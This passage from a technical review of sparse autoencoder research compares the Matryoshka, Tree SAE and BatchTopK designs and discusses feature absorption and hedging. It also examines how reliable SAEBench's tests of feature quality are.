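Gao and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about width on GPT-2 small. Wider TopK SAEs generally did better at probing with a single latent, and their latents were better described by simple token patterns and affected fewer of the model's output predictions when removed. The probing test searches all latents for the best match to each concept, so a wider dictionary offers more candidates. SCR is more demanding because a small group of latents must contain nearly everything that the classifier could use. A wide SAE can therefore have a latent that detects a concept very well, even if removing a small group of latents leaves much of the concept in place.

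### Similar reconstruction, different latents

Even when the design, width and L0 are fixed, a reconstruction score doesn't determine which latents an SAE has learned. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied only the training data, comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Loss recovered was only modestly lower than the reference at 5 million tokens and very close to it at 25 and 50 million. But when they paired the latents of BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B one to one with those of the reference, only 2% matched closely at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million.

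An unmatched latent isn't necessarily bad. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points also learned substantially different latents. Sparse probing scores also hardly changed with the amount of data. The experiment shows that many different dictionaries reconstruct about equally well, but not which is closest to the model's features.

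Ghosh and colleagues selected training data for SAEs by repeatedly adding the activation farthest from those already chosen. This gives more weight to unusual activations, especially long vectors. SAEs trained on these samples recovered less of the model's loss than SAEs trained on random samples of the same size, but they had higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons.

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why equal reconstruction doesn't guarantee equally useful latents. If a linear autoencoder's decoder directions are perpendicular and of length one, rotating them within the space they span gives new latents that reconstruct every input exactly as before. A classifier that uses all the latents does just as well after the rotation, but one that uses only a single latent may do much worse. For example, suppose one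 latent is 1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones, and another is 1 or −1 independently of sentiment. The first predicts sentiment perfectly. After a 45-degree rotation, each latent is a sum or difference of the original two and equals zero on half of the texts, so it can predict sentiment only 75% of the time.

Unlike a linear autoencoder, an SAE has a sparsity limit, which rules out many rotations because they would activate more latents. But the data from Ghosh and colleagues suggest that this limit still leaves a lot of freedom.

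Reconstruction scores also depend on the activations, which may contain little useful information. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained SAEs on the outputs of three image models for 909,873 CT and MRI images. The models were BiomedParse, which is a medical model, DINOv3, which is general-purpose, and a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. For each model, they trained 32 SAEs with different widths and sparsity settings, and used AUC (0.5 is chance) to measure how well the latents identified anatomical structures.

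| Image model | Variance explained by the SAEs | AUC from the full model output | AUC from SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 0.890–0.941 | 0.907 | About 0.82 (best setting) |
| DINOv3 | 0.649–0.841 | 0.912 | About 0.85 (best setting) |
| BiomedParse with random weights | 0.587–0.915 | Not reported | 0.606–0.651 (all settings) |

Some SAEs on the random model explained more variance than any SAE on DINOv3, yet their latents were far worse at classification. SAEs on DINOv3 also explained less variance than those on BiomedParse, the other trained model, but their best AUC was slightly higher.

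This study used only Matryoshka SAEs, so the study compares image models, not SAE designs. It shows that variance explained measures how faithfully an SAE copies its input, whatever that input contains. Without the AUC for the random model's full output, it's unclear how much information the SAEs lost and how much was already missing from that output.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a language model and did measure the activations directly. A classifier that read the whole residual stream was right 94% of the time on Pythia-1B and 84% on a copy with random weights, so the random copy's activations held less information for any SAE to capture. TopK SAEs trained on the random copy scored much lower on sparse probing and SCR. Here the reconstruction score, measured by the effect on the model's predictions, was lower too. But automated interpretability scores were only slightly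 lower, and TPP scores were higher. Karvonen and colleagues caution against comparing TPP across models, because the random copy's classifiers started from a much lower accuracy.

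## Why do Matryoshka autoencoders reconstruct worse and do better on tests of features?

At low L0, Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, yet they lead on most tests that use labelled concepts. Both results follow from one change to the training loss. Bussmann and colleagues named the design after Russian nesting dolls because it trains several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents.

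### Five dictionaries in one

Let x̂ₘ be the reconstruction that uses only the first m latents and the constant c. For a chosen list of widths M, the loss is

Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², summed over every m in M,

plus the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues used widths of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. One training step works like this:

1. The encoder computes readings for all 65,536 latents on a batch of 2,048 activations.
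2. BatchTopK keeps the largest 2,048 × k readings in the whole batch (81,920 at k = 40) and sets the rest to zero.
3. Starting from c, the decoder adds the contributions of the first 2,048 latents. The squared difference from x is the first error.
4. The decoder adds the contributions of the next 4,096 latents, which gives the error of the dictionary with 6,144. It continues in the same way to 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.
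5. The five errors are added up with equal weight, and their sum determines the update.

A latent among the first 2,048 contributes to all five reconstructions, while one among the last 34,816 contributes only to the largest. Training therefore puts widely useful latents first. Latents from all groups compete for the same k places. In a similar SAE with 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32, the innermost 2,304 latents made up 6% of the dictionary but 22 of the 32 active latents on an average token.

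Nesting applies only during training. The finished SAE uses all its latents together, with a fixed threshold, as a BatchTopK SAE does. Training with five nested dictionaries took about 50% longer.

### What absorption costs in the inner dictionary

In the earlier example of absorption, a parent feature was present on 25% of inputs and a child feature accompanied it on 5%. Both codes reconstructed every input perfectly, and the absorbed code needed fewer active latents. Now suppose that an inner dictionary contains the parent latent and the child latent lies outside it. On inputs with both features, whose directions are p and c, the two codes compare as follows:

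| | Correct code | Absorbed code |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Error of the full dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| Inner dictionary's reconstruction | p | nothing |
| Error of the inner dictionary | 1 | 2 |

In the absorbed code, the parent latent is off and the child latent supplies the directions for both features. The inner dictionary can't use the child latent, so it reconstructs neither feature.

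Absorption still frees one of the k places for another latent. In an ordinary TopK SAE, absorption is worthwhile if that extra latent reduces the error at all. In the nested version, the extra latent has to reduce the summed errors by more than 1. If the parent latent is in the first of five groups and the child latent is in the last, four dictionaries contain the parent without the child, so the reduction has to be more than 4. But if both latents are in the same group, every dictionary has either both or neither, and nesting does not discourage absorption.

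Bussmann and colleagues checked the mechanism on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree. They used ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and drew the inner widths at random at each step. Parent latents switched off when their children fired in the ordinary SAE but stayed on in the Matryoshka SAE, whose decoder directions matched the true features apart from small traces of other features.

The same contrast appeared in a four-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity had both a latent for "Lily" and a general one that also fired on the name.

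### Why the full reconstruction suffers

A Matryoshka SAE and a BatchTopK SAE of the same width can compute the same functions. BatchTopK training minimises the full dictionary's reconstruction error, while Matryoshka training minimises a sum in which that error is only one of five terms. If both reach their optimum, the Matryoshka SAE can at best tie on full reconstruction, and it will do worse whenever minimising the sum requires accepting more error in the full dictionary to reduce error in the inner ones.

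Keeping the parent latent active on inputs that contain both the parent and child features takes up one of a limited number of active latents, which could have reduced the error elsewhere. The smaller dictionaries also reconstruct less well than they could, because their latents have to be useful to the larger dictionaries too. When Bussmann and colleagues compared each nested dictionary with a separate BatchTopK SAE of the same width and a similar L0, the separate SAE explained more variance.

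Their experiments with variants of the loss, each trained on 200 million tokens, show a trade-off between reconstruction and feature quality. Weighting each dictionary's error by the number of latents that dictionary adds puts most of the weight on the full dictionary. This reduced the damage to the language model's predictions to about BatchTopK's level but worsened absorption and SCR. Using three dictionaries instead of five had a similar effect. Using ten improved absorption slightly but significantly worsened the scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability.

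In another variant, the errors of the larger dictionaries could no longer influence the latents of the smaller ones. Absorption improved at low L0, but the scores for loss recovered, sparse probing and SCR all got worse. So the smaller dictionaries' latents seem to benefit from being trained on the larger dictionaries' errors as well.

### How large are the gains?

For their main comparison, Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B in the same way as the other designs in SAEBench. At an L0 of 40, the cost in reconstruction was small and the fall in absorption was large:

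| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption score | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |

The Matryoshka SAE left 30% of the variance unexplained instead of 28%, so its reconstruction error was about 7% higher. The last row measures splitting.

First-letter features suit the Matryoshka design unusually well. "Starts with S" is a common feature but each word that starts with S is rare, so the general latent belongs in an inner dictionary and the latents for individual words belong in the outer ones. Concepts with a few common subtypes could benefit less, because the latents for the concept and its subtypes might end up in the same group.

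At higher L0, the Matryoshka SAE damaged the language model's predictions about as little as its competitors did, although it still explained less variance. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that its latents capture more of what the language model uses. They may be right, but most designs damage predictions about equally once L0 exceeds 100, so a tie there is weak evidence for their explanation.

Matryoshka SAEs also did better on most of the other tests on Gemma. They had large leads on SCR and TPP, and they beat BatchTopK on sparse probing at every L0 tested. Their automated interpretability scores were about equal to BatchTopK's.

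Composition also decreased. On average, each decoder direction's highest cosine similarity to another was considerably lower than in the other designs. Meta-SAEs, which rebuild decoder directions from a smaller set, explained 42% of the directions' variance in the widest Matryoshka dictionary and 55% in a BatchTopK SAE of the same width. This is probably because a narrow inner dictionary has room for "red" and "triangle" but not for every combination of colour and shape. When those two latents fire, a "red triangle" latent in an outer group would add the same directions again.

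As the SAEs grew from 4,000 to 16,000 to 65,000 latents, the Matryoshka ones improved or held steady on almost every measure, while the other designs often got worse. Karvonen and colleagues also found this for SCR. This pattern may matter more in practice than the Matryoshka lead at any one width, because a researcher who wants specific latents no longer has to give up general ones.

### Where the advantage fades

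Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs lead by 30–40% on SCR and absorption. They do not explain why this lead often disappears above an L0 of 200, but ordinary SAEs have less absorption when more latents can fire, so there is less for nesting to reduce.

The lead also depends on the language model. Matryoshka SAEs had no lead on SCR in Pythia-160M, and Bussmann and colleagues found none on a model trained only on chess games, where the true state of the board provides known features. Matryoshka SAEs represented the board about as well as the other designs up to an L0 of about 150, and slightly worse above that. The chess model's activations have only 512 dimensions, so an L0 of 150 is already large relative to their size.

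On the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1. They kept this lead in a version with a much deeper hierarchy. But the benchmark may overstate their advantage, because about two-thirds of its features belong to 128 trees and the innermost dictionary happened to have 128 latents. In a language model, nobody knows which inner widths would fit the features.

At an L0 of 15, the Matryoshka SAEs' scores dropped sharply and many latents died. Part of the problem is the usual auxiliary loss, which trains dead latents to reconstruct what the full SAE has missed. But a dead latent in the innermost group needs to reduce the much larger error of that group's small dictionary. *SynthSAEBench* therefore introduces a separate auxiliary loss for each group, using the error at that group's width. This improved the Matryoshka SAEs, especially at low L0, but some latents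 still died. Most of these fired occasionally, which suggests that training had settled into a poor local minimum.

### Narrow dictionaries mix features

Nesting also has a drawback that absorption tests can't detect. An inner dictionary is a narrow SAE, which lowers its error by mixing features it has no room to represent separately. Chanin and colleagues call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*.

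The parent and child from the absorption example also illustrate hedging. The inner dictionary has no latent for the child, so the arithmetic is the same as in the earlier case where only one of two latents could fire. Pointing the parent latent along p + 0.24c instead of p lowers the inner dictionary's average squared error from 0.050 to 0.038.

Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with a single latent on features with these frequencies. The latent's encoder template and decoder direction each contained about a quarter as much of the child feature as of the parent. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help, because the child never appears without its parent, so mixing it in doesn't make the latent fire more often.

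They then weakened the link between the features, so that the second was present on 20% of inputs with the first and 10% of inputs without it. A weak L1 penalty still led to mixing, but a strong one prevented it. When they swapped the two percentages, the latent contained a *negative* amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty again made no difference. SAEs with two latents learned both features correctly whether the correlation was positive or negative, so the mixing came from having too few latents.

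Absorption and hedging distort the parent latent in different ways:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure to activate few latents | Pressure to lower reconstruction error |
| Encoder template | p − c | p plus some of c |
| Decoder direction | p | p plus some of c |
| Relation between the features | One implies the other | Any correlation |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |

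Narrowing an SAE to avoid absorption therefore increases hedging. A Matryoshka SAE contains both narrow and wide dictionaries, and its inner latents have to help reconstruct the input in all of them.

This is another reason Matryoshka autoencoders reconstruct worse. If the parent latent points along p + 0.24c, it adds some of the child feature whenever the parent appears alone. A latent's strength can't be negative, so the child latent can't subtract the excess. Unless another latent corrects it, a squared error of about 0.05 remains on each such input, even with the full dictionary.

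First-letter tests would barely detect this hedging. How much of a child feature leaks into its parent's latent depends on how often the two occur together, and any single word is a tiny share of the tokens that start with its letter. The absorption scores therefore come from a case where nesting helps a lot and causes very little hedging.

### Hedging in language-model SAEs

To look for hedging without knowing the true features, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it on 250 million tokens. They also continued training the original SAE on the same tokens. If an old latent had been covering part of a feature that now has its own latent, its decoder direction should lose that part. Their measure, the hedging degree, is

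h = average over old latents of (‖P_new δ‖ − ‖P_rand δ‖).

Here δ is the difference between an old latent's decoder direction in the extended SAE and in the original one. P_new keeps the part of δ that lies in the space spanned by the 64 new directions, and P_rand does the same for 64 random directions. A positive value means the old latents changed along the new directions more than expected by chance.

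On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far greater in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. Hedging declined with width but was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest width tested. L0 had much less effect, although BatchTopK SAEs with a very low L0 had more hedging. BatchTopK SAEs also appeared to hedge more than L1 SAEs, perhaps because the L1 penalty discourages mixing positively correlated features.

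For example, a latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents learned to fire on style sheets (CSS files) in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link to style sheets. This is the sort of general latent that would have absorbed part of a missing specific one.

The hedging degree probably also includes some composition. If an SAE has a "red triangle" latent and gains a "red" one, the old latent may lose its red part, and the hedging degree will include that change. Chanin and colleagues measured it only in L1 and BatchTopK SAEs, so the amount of hedging inside a Matryoshka SAE is still inferred from the width of its inner dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues' innermost dictionary had 2,048 latents, well within the range where separate SAEs hedge heavily.

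Hedging may also partly explain why Matryoshka SAEs improve with width. If the inner dictionaries keep the same proportions, the innermost has only 128 latents in an SAE with 4,096. Widening the SAE then also widens the dictionary where hedging is worst.

### Reweighting the five errors

Absorption subtracts some of the child from the parent latent's encoder template, and hedging adds some. Chanin and colleagues propose to balance the two by giving each dictionary's error its own weight βₘ:

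Σ βₘ‖x − x̂ₘ‖².

Setting every weight to 1 gives the standard Matryoshka loss. Setting all but the outermost to zero gives an ordinary SAE.

One experiment used artificial data with a parent feature and three children, each present on 15% of the inputs containing the parent. The inner dictionary had one latent. When the weight on the inner dictionary's error was zero, the parent latent showed absorption, and when training used only that error, the latent showed hedging. At a weight of 0.25, the two effects nearly cancelled, and the SAE learned almost exactly the right features.

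No single weight works as well if the children differ in frequency. When the children were active on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, the best weight was about 0.17, but the parent latent still contained a little of the most common child, and its encoder still subtracted a little of the rarest. Perfect balance would need a separate weight for each latent or pair of latents, which Chanin and colleagues leave to future work.

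Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with widths of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 and an L0 of 40. The outermost error had a weight of 1, and each step inwards multiplied the weight by the same factor. They tested different factors with ten random seeds each. SAEs with a factor of about 0.75, which gives the innermost error a weight of 0.32, did better on TPP, splitting and sparse probing than either ordinary SAEs or standard Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption remained low. SCR scores, however, kept improving at higher factors, and they can't fully explain why SCR and TPP give different results.

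This seems to conflict with Bussmann and colleagues' finding that a weighted loss made features worse, but their weights were much more extreme. With their five standard widths, their rule would give the innermost error only 1/17 of the outermost error's weight. The inner dictionaries also differed in size. One with 128 latents should hedge more than one with 2,048, so lowering its weight should help more, and 0.75 may not be the best factor for the original widths.

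Lowering the inner weights should also improve full reconstruction, since it moves the loss closer to that of an ordinary SAE. If it improves TPP and sparse probing too, then standard Matryoshka SAEs lose some reconstruction quality without gaining better features.

### Reusing a core of latents

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) tried to make the inner latents more consistent between training runs. The method repeatedly trained Matryoshka SAEs and kept the latents that contributed most to the language model's predictions. After seven rounds, 197 latents remained, and their encoder templates served as a fixed core for new SAEs. The fixed core improved absorption and RAVEL scores, but automated interpretability dropped sharply at the lowest L0 values. In the main version, the core latents can fire without counting towards the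 sparsity budget, though a version with the usual budget showed similar trends.

### Training one SAE for many values of k

The argument that nesting must worsen reconstruction holds only if ordinary training finds the best possible SAE. It may not, and a different loss could then improve reconstruction. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where this appears to happen.

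Their SAE ranks the latents on each input by strength and reconstructs the input from the strongest one, the strongest two, and so on up to K. The loss is the average error over all these reconstructions:

(1/K) Σ ‖x − x̂ⱼ‖², for j from 1 to K,

where x̂ⱼ uses the j strongest latents. A Matryoshka loss limits *which* latents a reconstruction may use, while this one limits *how many*. The extra reconstructions cost little, because each adds one latent to the last. In an optimised implementation, a training step took 10.05 milliseconds instead of 9.92 for TopK. Computing the error only at j = 1, 8, 16 and so on up to 128 worked equally well.

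Balagansky and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. A single SAE with K = 128 matched or beat TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs trained separately for different L0 values. It did so even at an L0 of 128, where a TopK SAE trained only for that value should have had the advantage. This suggests that ordinary TopK training does not reach the best reconstruction it could.

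The new SAE also scored almost the same on automated interpretability whether it was trained for an L0 of 32 or 128, while TopK and BatchTopK SAEs scored lower when trained for 128. Its training loss may help by making the strongest latents useful on their own.

But latents with good descriptions can still show absorption, and there is reason to expect this loss to encourage it. Suppose an input contains both the parent and the child feature, each at strength 1. If only one latent may be used, the correct code has to omit one of the features, which leaves an error of 1. An absorbed child latent, which points along p + c, leaves no error. Reconstructing from very few latents therefore rewards the combined latent that a Matryoshka loss penalises. Balagansky and colleagues did not test absorption, SCR or TPP, so their result shows that reconstruction and automated interpretability can improve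 together, but not whether the latents have fewer gaps.

### Tree SAE: requiring the parent to fire

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) tested absorption and reconstruction together in *Tree SAE*. Their design keeps the nested loss but adds an explicit tree. Each latent outside the innermost group has at most one parent, assigned from an earlier group, and can fire only if that parent fires too. If "short" is a child of "starts with S", it cannot fire while "starts with S" is off, so the absorbed code is impossible.

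The tree has to change during training, since a latent whose parent rarely fires may never become useful. The training procedure periodically moves dead latents, those that have not fired for 10 million tokens, to parents with a large total reconstruction error relative to their number of children. Halfway through training, it detaches the remaining dead latents from their parents so that they can fire independently.

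Cao and colleagues compared Tree SAEs with TopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, using about 24,000 latents and L0 values from 32 to 80. Tree SAEs explained more variance than both TopK and Matryoshka SAEs and did less damage to the model's predictions. They had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs, and similar automated interpretability scores. Composition was slightly worse than in Matryoshka SAEs but much better than in TopK SAEs. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed best but did worse than TopK SAEs on absorption, splitting and composition, as they had in other comparisons.

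A Tree SAE can beat TopK on reconstruction. This doesn't contradict the earlier argument, because the two designs can't compute the same functions. Whether a child latent fires depends on its parent as well as its own reading, so the encoder can use information that a TopK encoder ignores. Cao and colleagues did not test whether this explains the gain, but they found that applying the auxiliary loss only to the innermost group improved reconstruction but also produced more dead latents. Part of the gain may therefore come from training choices like this.

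Requiring a parent to fire with its child can introduce a different error. In one Tree SAE, a latent that mainly fired on words such as "today" and "morning" also fired weakly wherever another latent responded to "Republican" or "Democrat". Absorption tests detect cases that a general latent misses, so they would not penalise extra firings like these. Cao and colleagues checked for unrelated pairs by training a probe for each child's concept and testing whether the parent and child directions were both among the five closest to the probe. More pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in the other designs, but some failed.

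On the measures that Cao and colleagues used, a Tree SAE kept nearly all of Matryoshka's advantage over TopK and reconstructed better than either. This suggests that low absorption does not always require worse reconstruction. However, the comparison covers one layer of a small model and does not include SCR, TPP or sparse probing, and Tree SAEs had more dead latents than the other designs.

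## How far can the tests of feature quality be trusted?

Much of the evidence that some designs learn better latents than others comes from SAEBench, whose tests measure feature quality only indirectly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, audited six of its tests: RAVEL, SCR, TPP, automated interpretability and two versions of sparse probing. The standard version of sparse probing uses five datasets, while a newer version, sae-probes, uses 113 and tunes each classifier by cross-validation. Chanin checked how much each score varies when the SAE stays the same, how it changes during training, and how well it agrees with the ground truth on artificial data.

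### Testing one autoencoder five times

Chanin ran each test five times on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed.

| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
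| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents switched off | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents switched off | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column gives the smallest gap that would be statistically significant if a researcher tested two SAEs once each. If s is the standard deviation of one score, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2 · s. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so the usual multiplier of 1.96 rises to 2.78. The smallest significant gap is therefore 2.78 × √2 × s, or about 3.93s.

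TPP is by far the noisiest test. Its standard deviation was 23% of the mean score with 50 latents switched off and 39% with 10. With 50, one SAE would have to score nearly twice as high as another for a single comparison to show a real difference.

These thresholds cast doubt on small gains. OrtSAE beat BatchTopK on SCR by 0.014 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, less than half the threshold for SCR with 10 latents. But noise can't explain a large lead that recurs at many L0 values. Karvonen and colleagues found Matryoshka SAEs ahead by 30–40% on SCR, while repeated SCR runs on this one SAE varied by only about 3–6%.

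### Scores that fall during training

Chanin then trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B for 1.5 billion tokens each, saving copies during training. Reconstruction, automated interpretability, both versions of sparse probing and the combined RAVEL score all improved with training. TPP improved when the test switched off 10 latents or fewer, but got worse in all four SAEs when it switched off 50 or more. SCR with 10 latents fell in both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 per billion tokens at an L0 of 50 and by 0.033 at an L0 of 100. In the Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 50, it rose by 0.005. At these rates, another billion tokens would raise Matryoshka's score relative to BatchTopK's by 0.07 at an L0 of 50, almost entirely because BatchTopK's score would fall.

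A test score may fall during training because the features get worse, although Chanin takes a fall as a sign that the test measures something other than quality. Training rewards better reconstruction, which can come with worse features. In the five-feature experiment in *Sparse but Wrong*, training moved an SAE away from the correct latents. BatchTopK SAEs might also develop more absorption as they train, and a good test would then show a decline. The falling scores are a reason to doubt the tests, but comparing SAE latents with known features gives better evidence.

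Chanin also used the saved copies to measure how well each test separates different SAEs, dividing the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by the typical fluctuation within a training run. The ratio was 14 for reconstruction error, 5–7 for sae-probes, about 4 for standard sparse probing with one latent, and below 2 for automated interpretability. Researchers can therefore detect small changes in reconstruction that they would miss on any test of feature quality, which may help explain why they still use the frontier.

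Variants of a single design are even harder to tell apart. Chanin trained Matryoshka SAEs with one to four inner dictionaries per training step, using three random seeds for each setting. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the settings: four basic measures such as reconstruction error, sae-probes with one or five latents, and the combined RAVEL score. On SCR and TPP with 10 latents, a different setting scored best on each seed. Reconstruction was best with one inner dictionary on all three seeds, whereas the sae-probes score with five latents was highest with two inner dictionaries.

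### Agreement with known features

For the third check, Chanin trained 35 SAEs (five designs at seven L0 values each) on the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench* and adapted sparse probing, SCR and TPP to these data. A typical probing question is whether a certain feature, or a combination of two or three, is present. Chanin then calculated rank correlations between the test scores and MCC, which measures how closely the latents' directions match the true features.

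| Test | 10 latents switched off | 100 latents | 500 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |

SCR tracked feature quality fairly well with 10 latents, but with 500 it tended to give better SAEs lower scores. Chanin built a perfect SAE by hand, giving its 4,096 latents exactly the directions and activations of the 4,096 most common features. Even SCR with 10 latents ranked this SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

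One possible reason is that a perfect SAE represents an unwanted feature with a single latent, but the test switches off ten. The other nine may carry information that the classifier needs. An SAE that spreads the unwanted feature over ten latents doesn't have this problem. The same effect could make scores fall during training, if concepts become concentrated in fewer latents.

SCR's correlation with MCC also depended heavily on the data. It ranged from −0.10 to +0.90 across three variants of the artificial dataset, although each variant had only five trained SAEs.

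TPP's positive correlations with larger numbers of latents are not very reassuring, because TPP correlated negatively (−0.49 to −0.69) with F1, which measures how accurately latents detect features. TPP also correlated more strongly with MCC when the test used features that had no latent of their own.

Sparse probing did best, with a correlation with MCC between +0.48 and +0.87 on questions that involved features the SAE could represent. On questions about features without a latent, the correlation was weak or negative, as it should be. However, the test has a ceiling. With 16 latents, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin couldn't check RAVEL or automated interpretability this way, because both require a real language model or real text.

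Chanin also found a weakness in the more reliable tests by shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE. Every latent fired as before but added another latent's direction to the output. Scores on automated interpretability and both versions of sparse probing barely changed, because these tests depend only on how latents fire. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. RAVEL would then be the only one of the six audited tests that can detect a latent with the wrong direction.

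### What remains of the case for Matryoshka autoencoders

Given the audit, Matryoshka's lead on TPP is weak evidence that its features are better. Its lead on SCR is somewhat stronger evidence, because Karvonen and colleagues switched off 20 latents, a number at which SCR still correlated positively with MCC. Its lead on RAVEL comes from a test with little noise, but the audit does not show how well that test tracks true features.

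Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK on standard sparse probing at every L0 that Bussmann and colleagues tested. That consistency is more convincing than any single gap, but a larger collection of datasets gives weaker support. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAE designs, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka, on 113 datasets they had assembled. They trained classifiers on 16 latents and took each design's best average result at any L0. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

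Chanin did not audit the absorption score because it diagnoses one fault and does not measure overall quality. The audit therefore neither confirms nor undermines Matryoshka's largest gain, a roughly tenfold lower absorption score. Noise is unlikely to explain such a large gap, which also agrees with the theory and the toy models, but the gap was measured only on first-letter tasks.

Tests on artificial data have ranked Matryoshka SAEs differently. In *SynthSAEBench*, they had the best MCC and F1 of the five designs. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the same benchmark with their own settings, and Matryoshka came last of four designs on the average cosine similarity between true features and their closest latents. At an L0 of 20, the average was 0.31 for Matryoshka, 0.32 for BatchTopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU and 0.64 for TopK. At an L0 of 100, Matryoshka was again last, at 0.38. Neither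 setting was close to the true L0 of 34, and the two papers measured recovery differently. Matryoshka's advantage on these data may therefore depend on L0 and other training choices.

### How well do nearly random autoencoders score?

In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, good reconstruction scores went with poor recovery of the features (even TopK, the best design, recovered only 43% in the more realistic of two versions). To find out whether other tests are equally undemanding, they trained SAEs on language models with one part fixed at, or close to, its random starting values:

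- In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions are random and never change.
- In the soft-frozen version, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder templates are random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160.

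| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but this holds only if one picks the best baseline for each test, because no single baseline did well on all of them. In 30 comparisons across three layers of two models, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on variance explained, in 21 on sparse probing with one latent and in 20 on RAVEL.

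The baselines also learn more than their names suggest. Sparse probing depends only on the encoder, which the frozen-decoder version trains freely. The soft-frozen version has considerable freedom too. If r is a latent's random starting direction and f is a feature's direction perpendicular to it, the latent can move to

0.8r + 0.6f.

This direction has length one, stays within the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Almost any random direction in 2,304 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to a given feature, so such a direction is nearly always available. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of starting with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a particular feature. That rules out close alignment, but a similarity of 0.6 may be enough for a successful edit. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity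 of only about 0.31, the RAVEL score fell to 0.681.

Even so, the experiment shows that baselines with random components already score high on the tests. On sparse probing, a single latent with a random encoder template was right 64% of the time, about as often as a single entry of the residual stream (65%). Full training raised this to only 72%, which leaves a narrow range for differences between trained designs. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the difference in score on each test.

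### Faults in the most influential latents

Averages over all latents can also hide problems in the few that contribute most. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* proposes five requirements for an SAE: each latent should represent one concept, no two should represent the same one, the dictionary should cover all relevant concepts, no latents should be dead, and only a few should fire at once. To check the first requirement, it introduces DAME, the test in which a language model ranks three texts by how strongly a latent fires on them.

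Yes-or-no questions can give a wrong description a good score. If a latent fires on one token in 10,000 and the test texts are random, "does not fire" is nearly always the right answer. DAME avoids this by using a ranking of three texts, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the latent's range. In a check on 80 artificial features, the researchers compared each correct description with one that swapped the strong and middling cases. DAME scored the correct description higher every time, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22 features.

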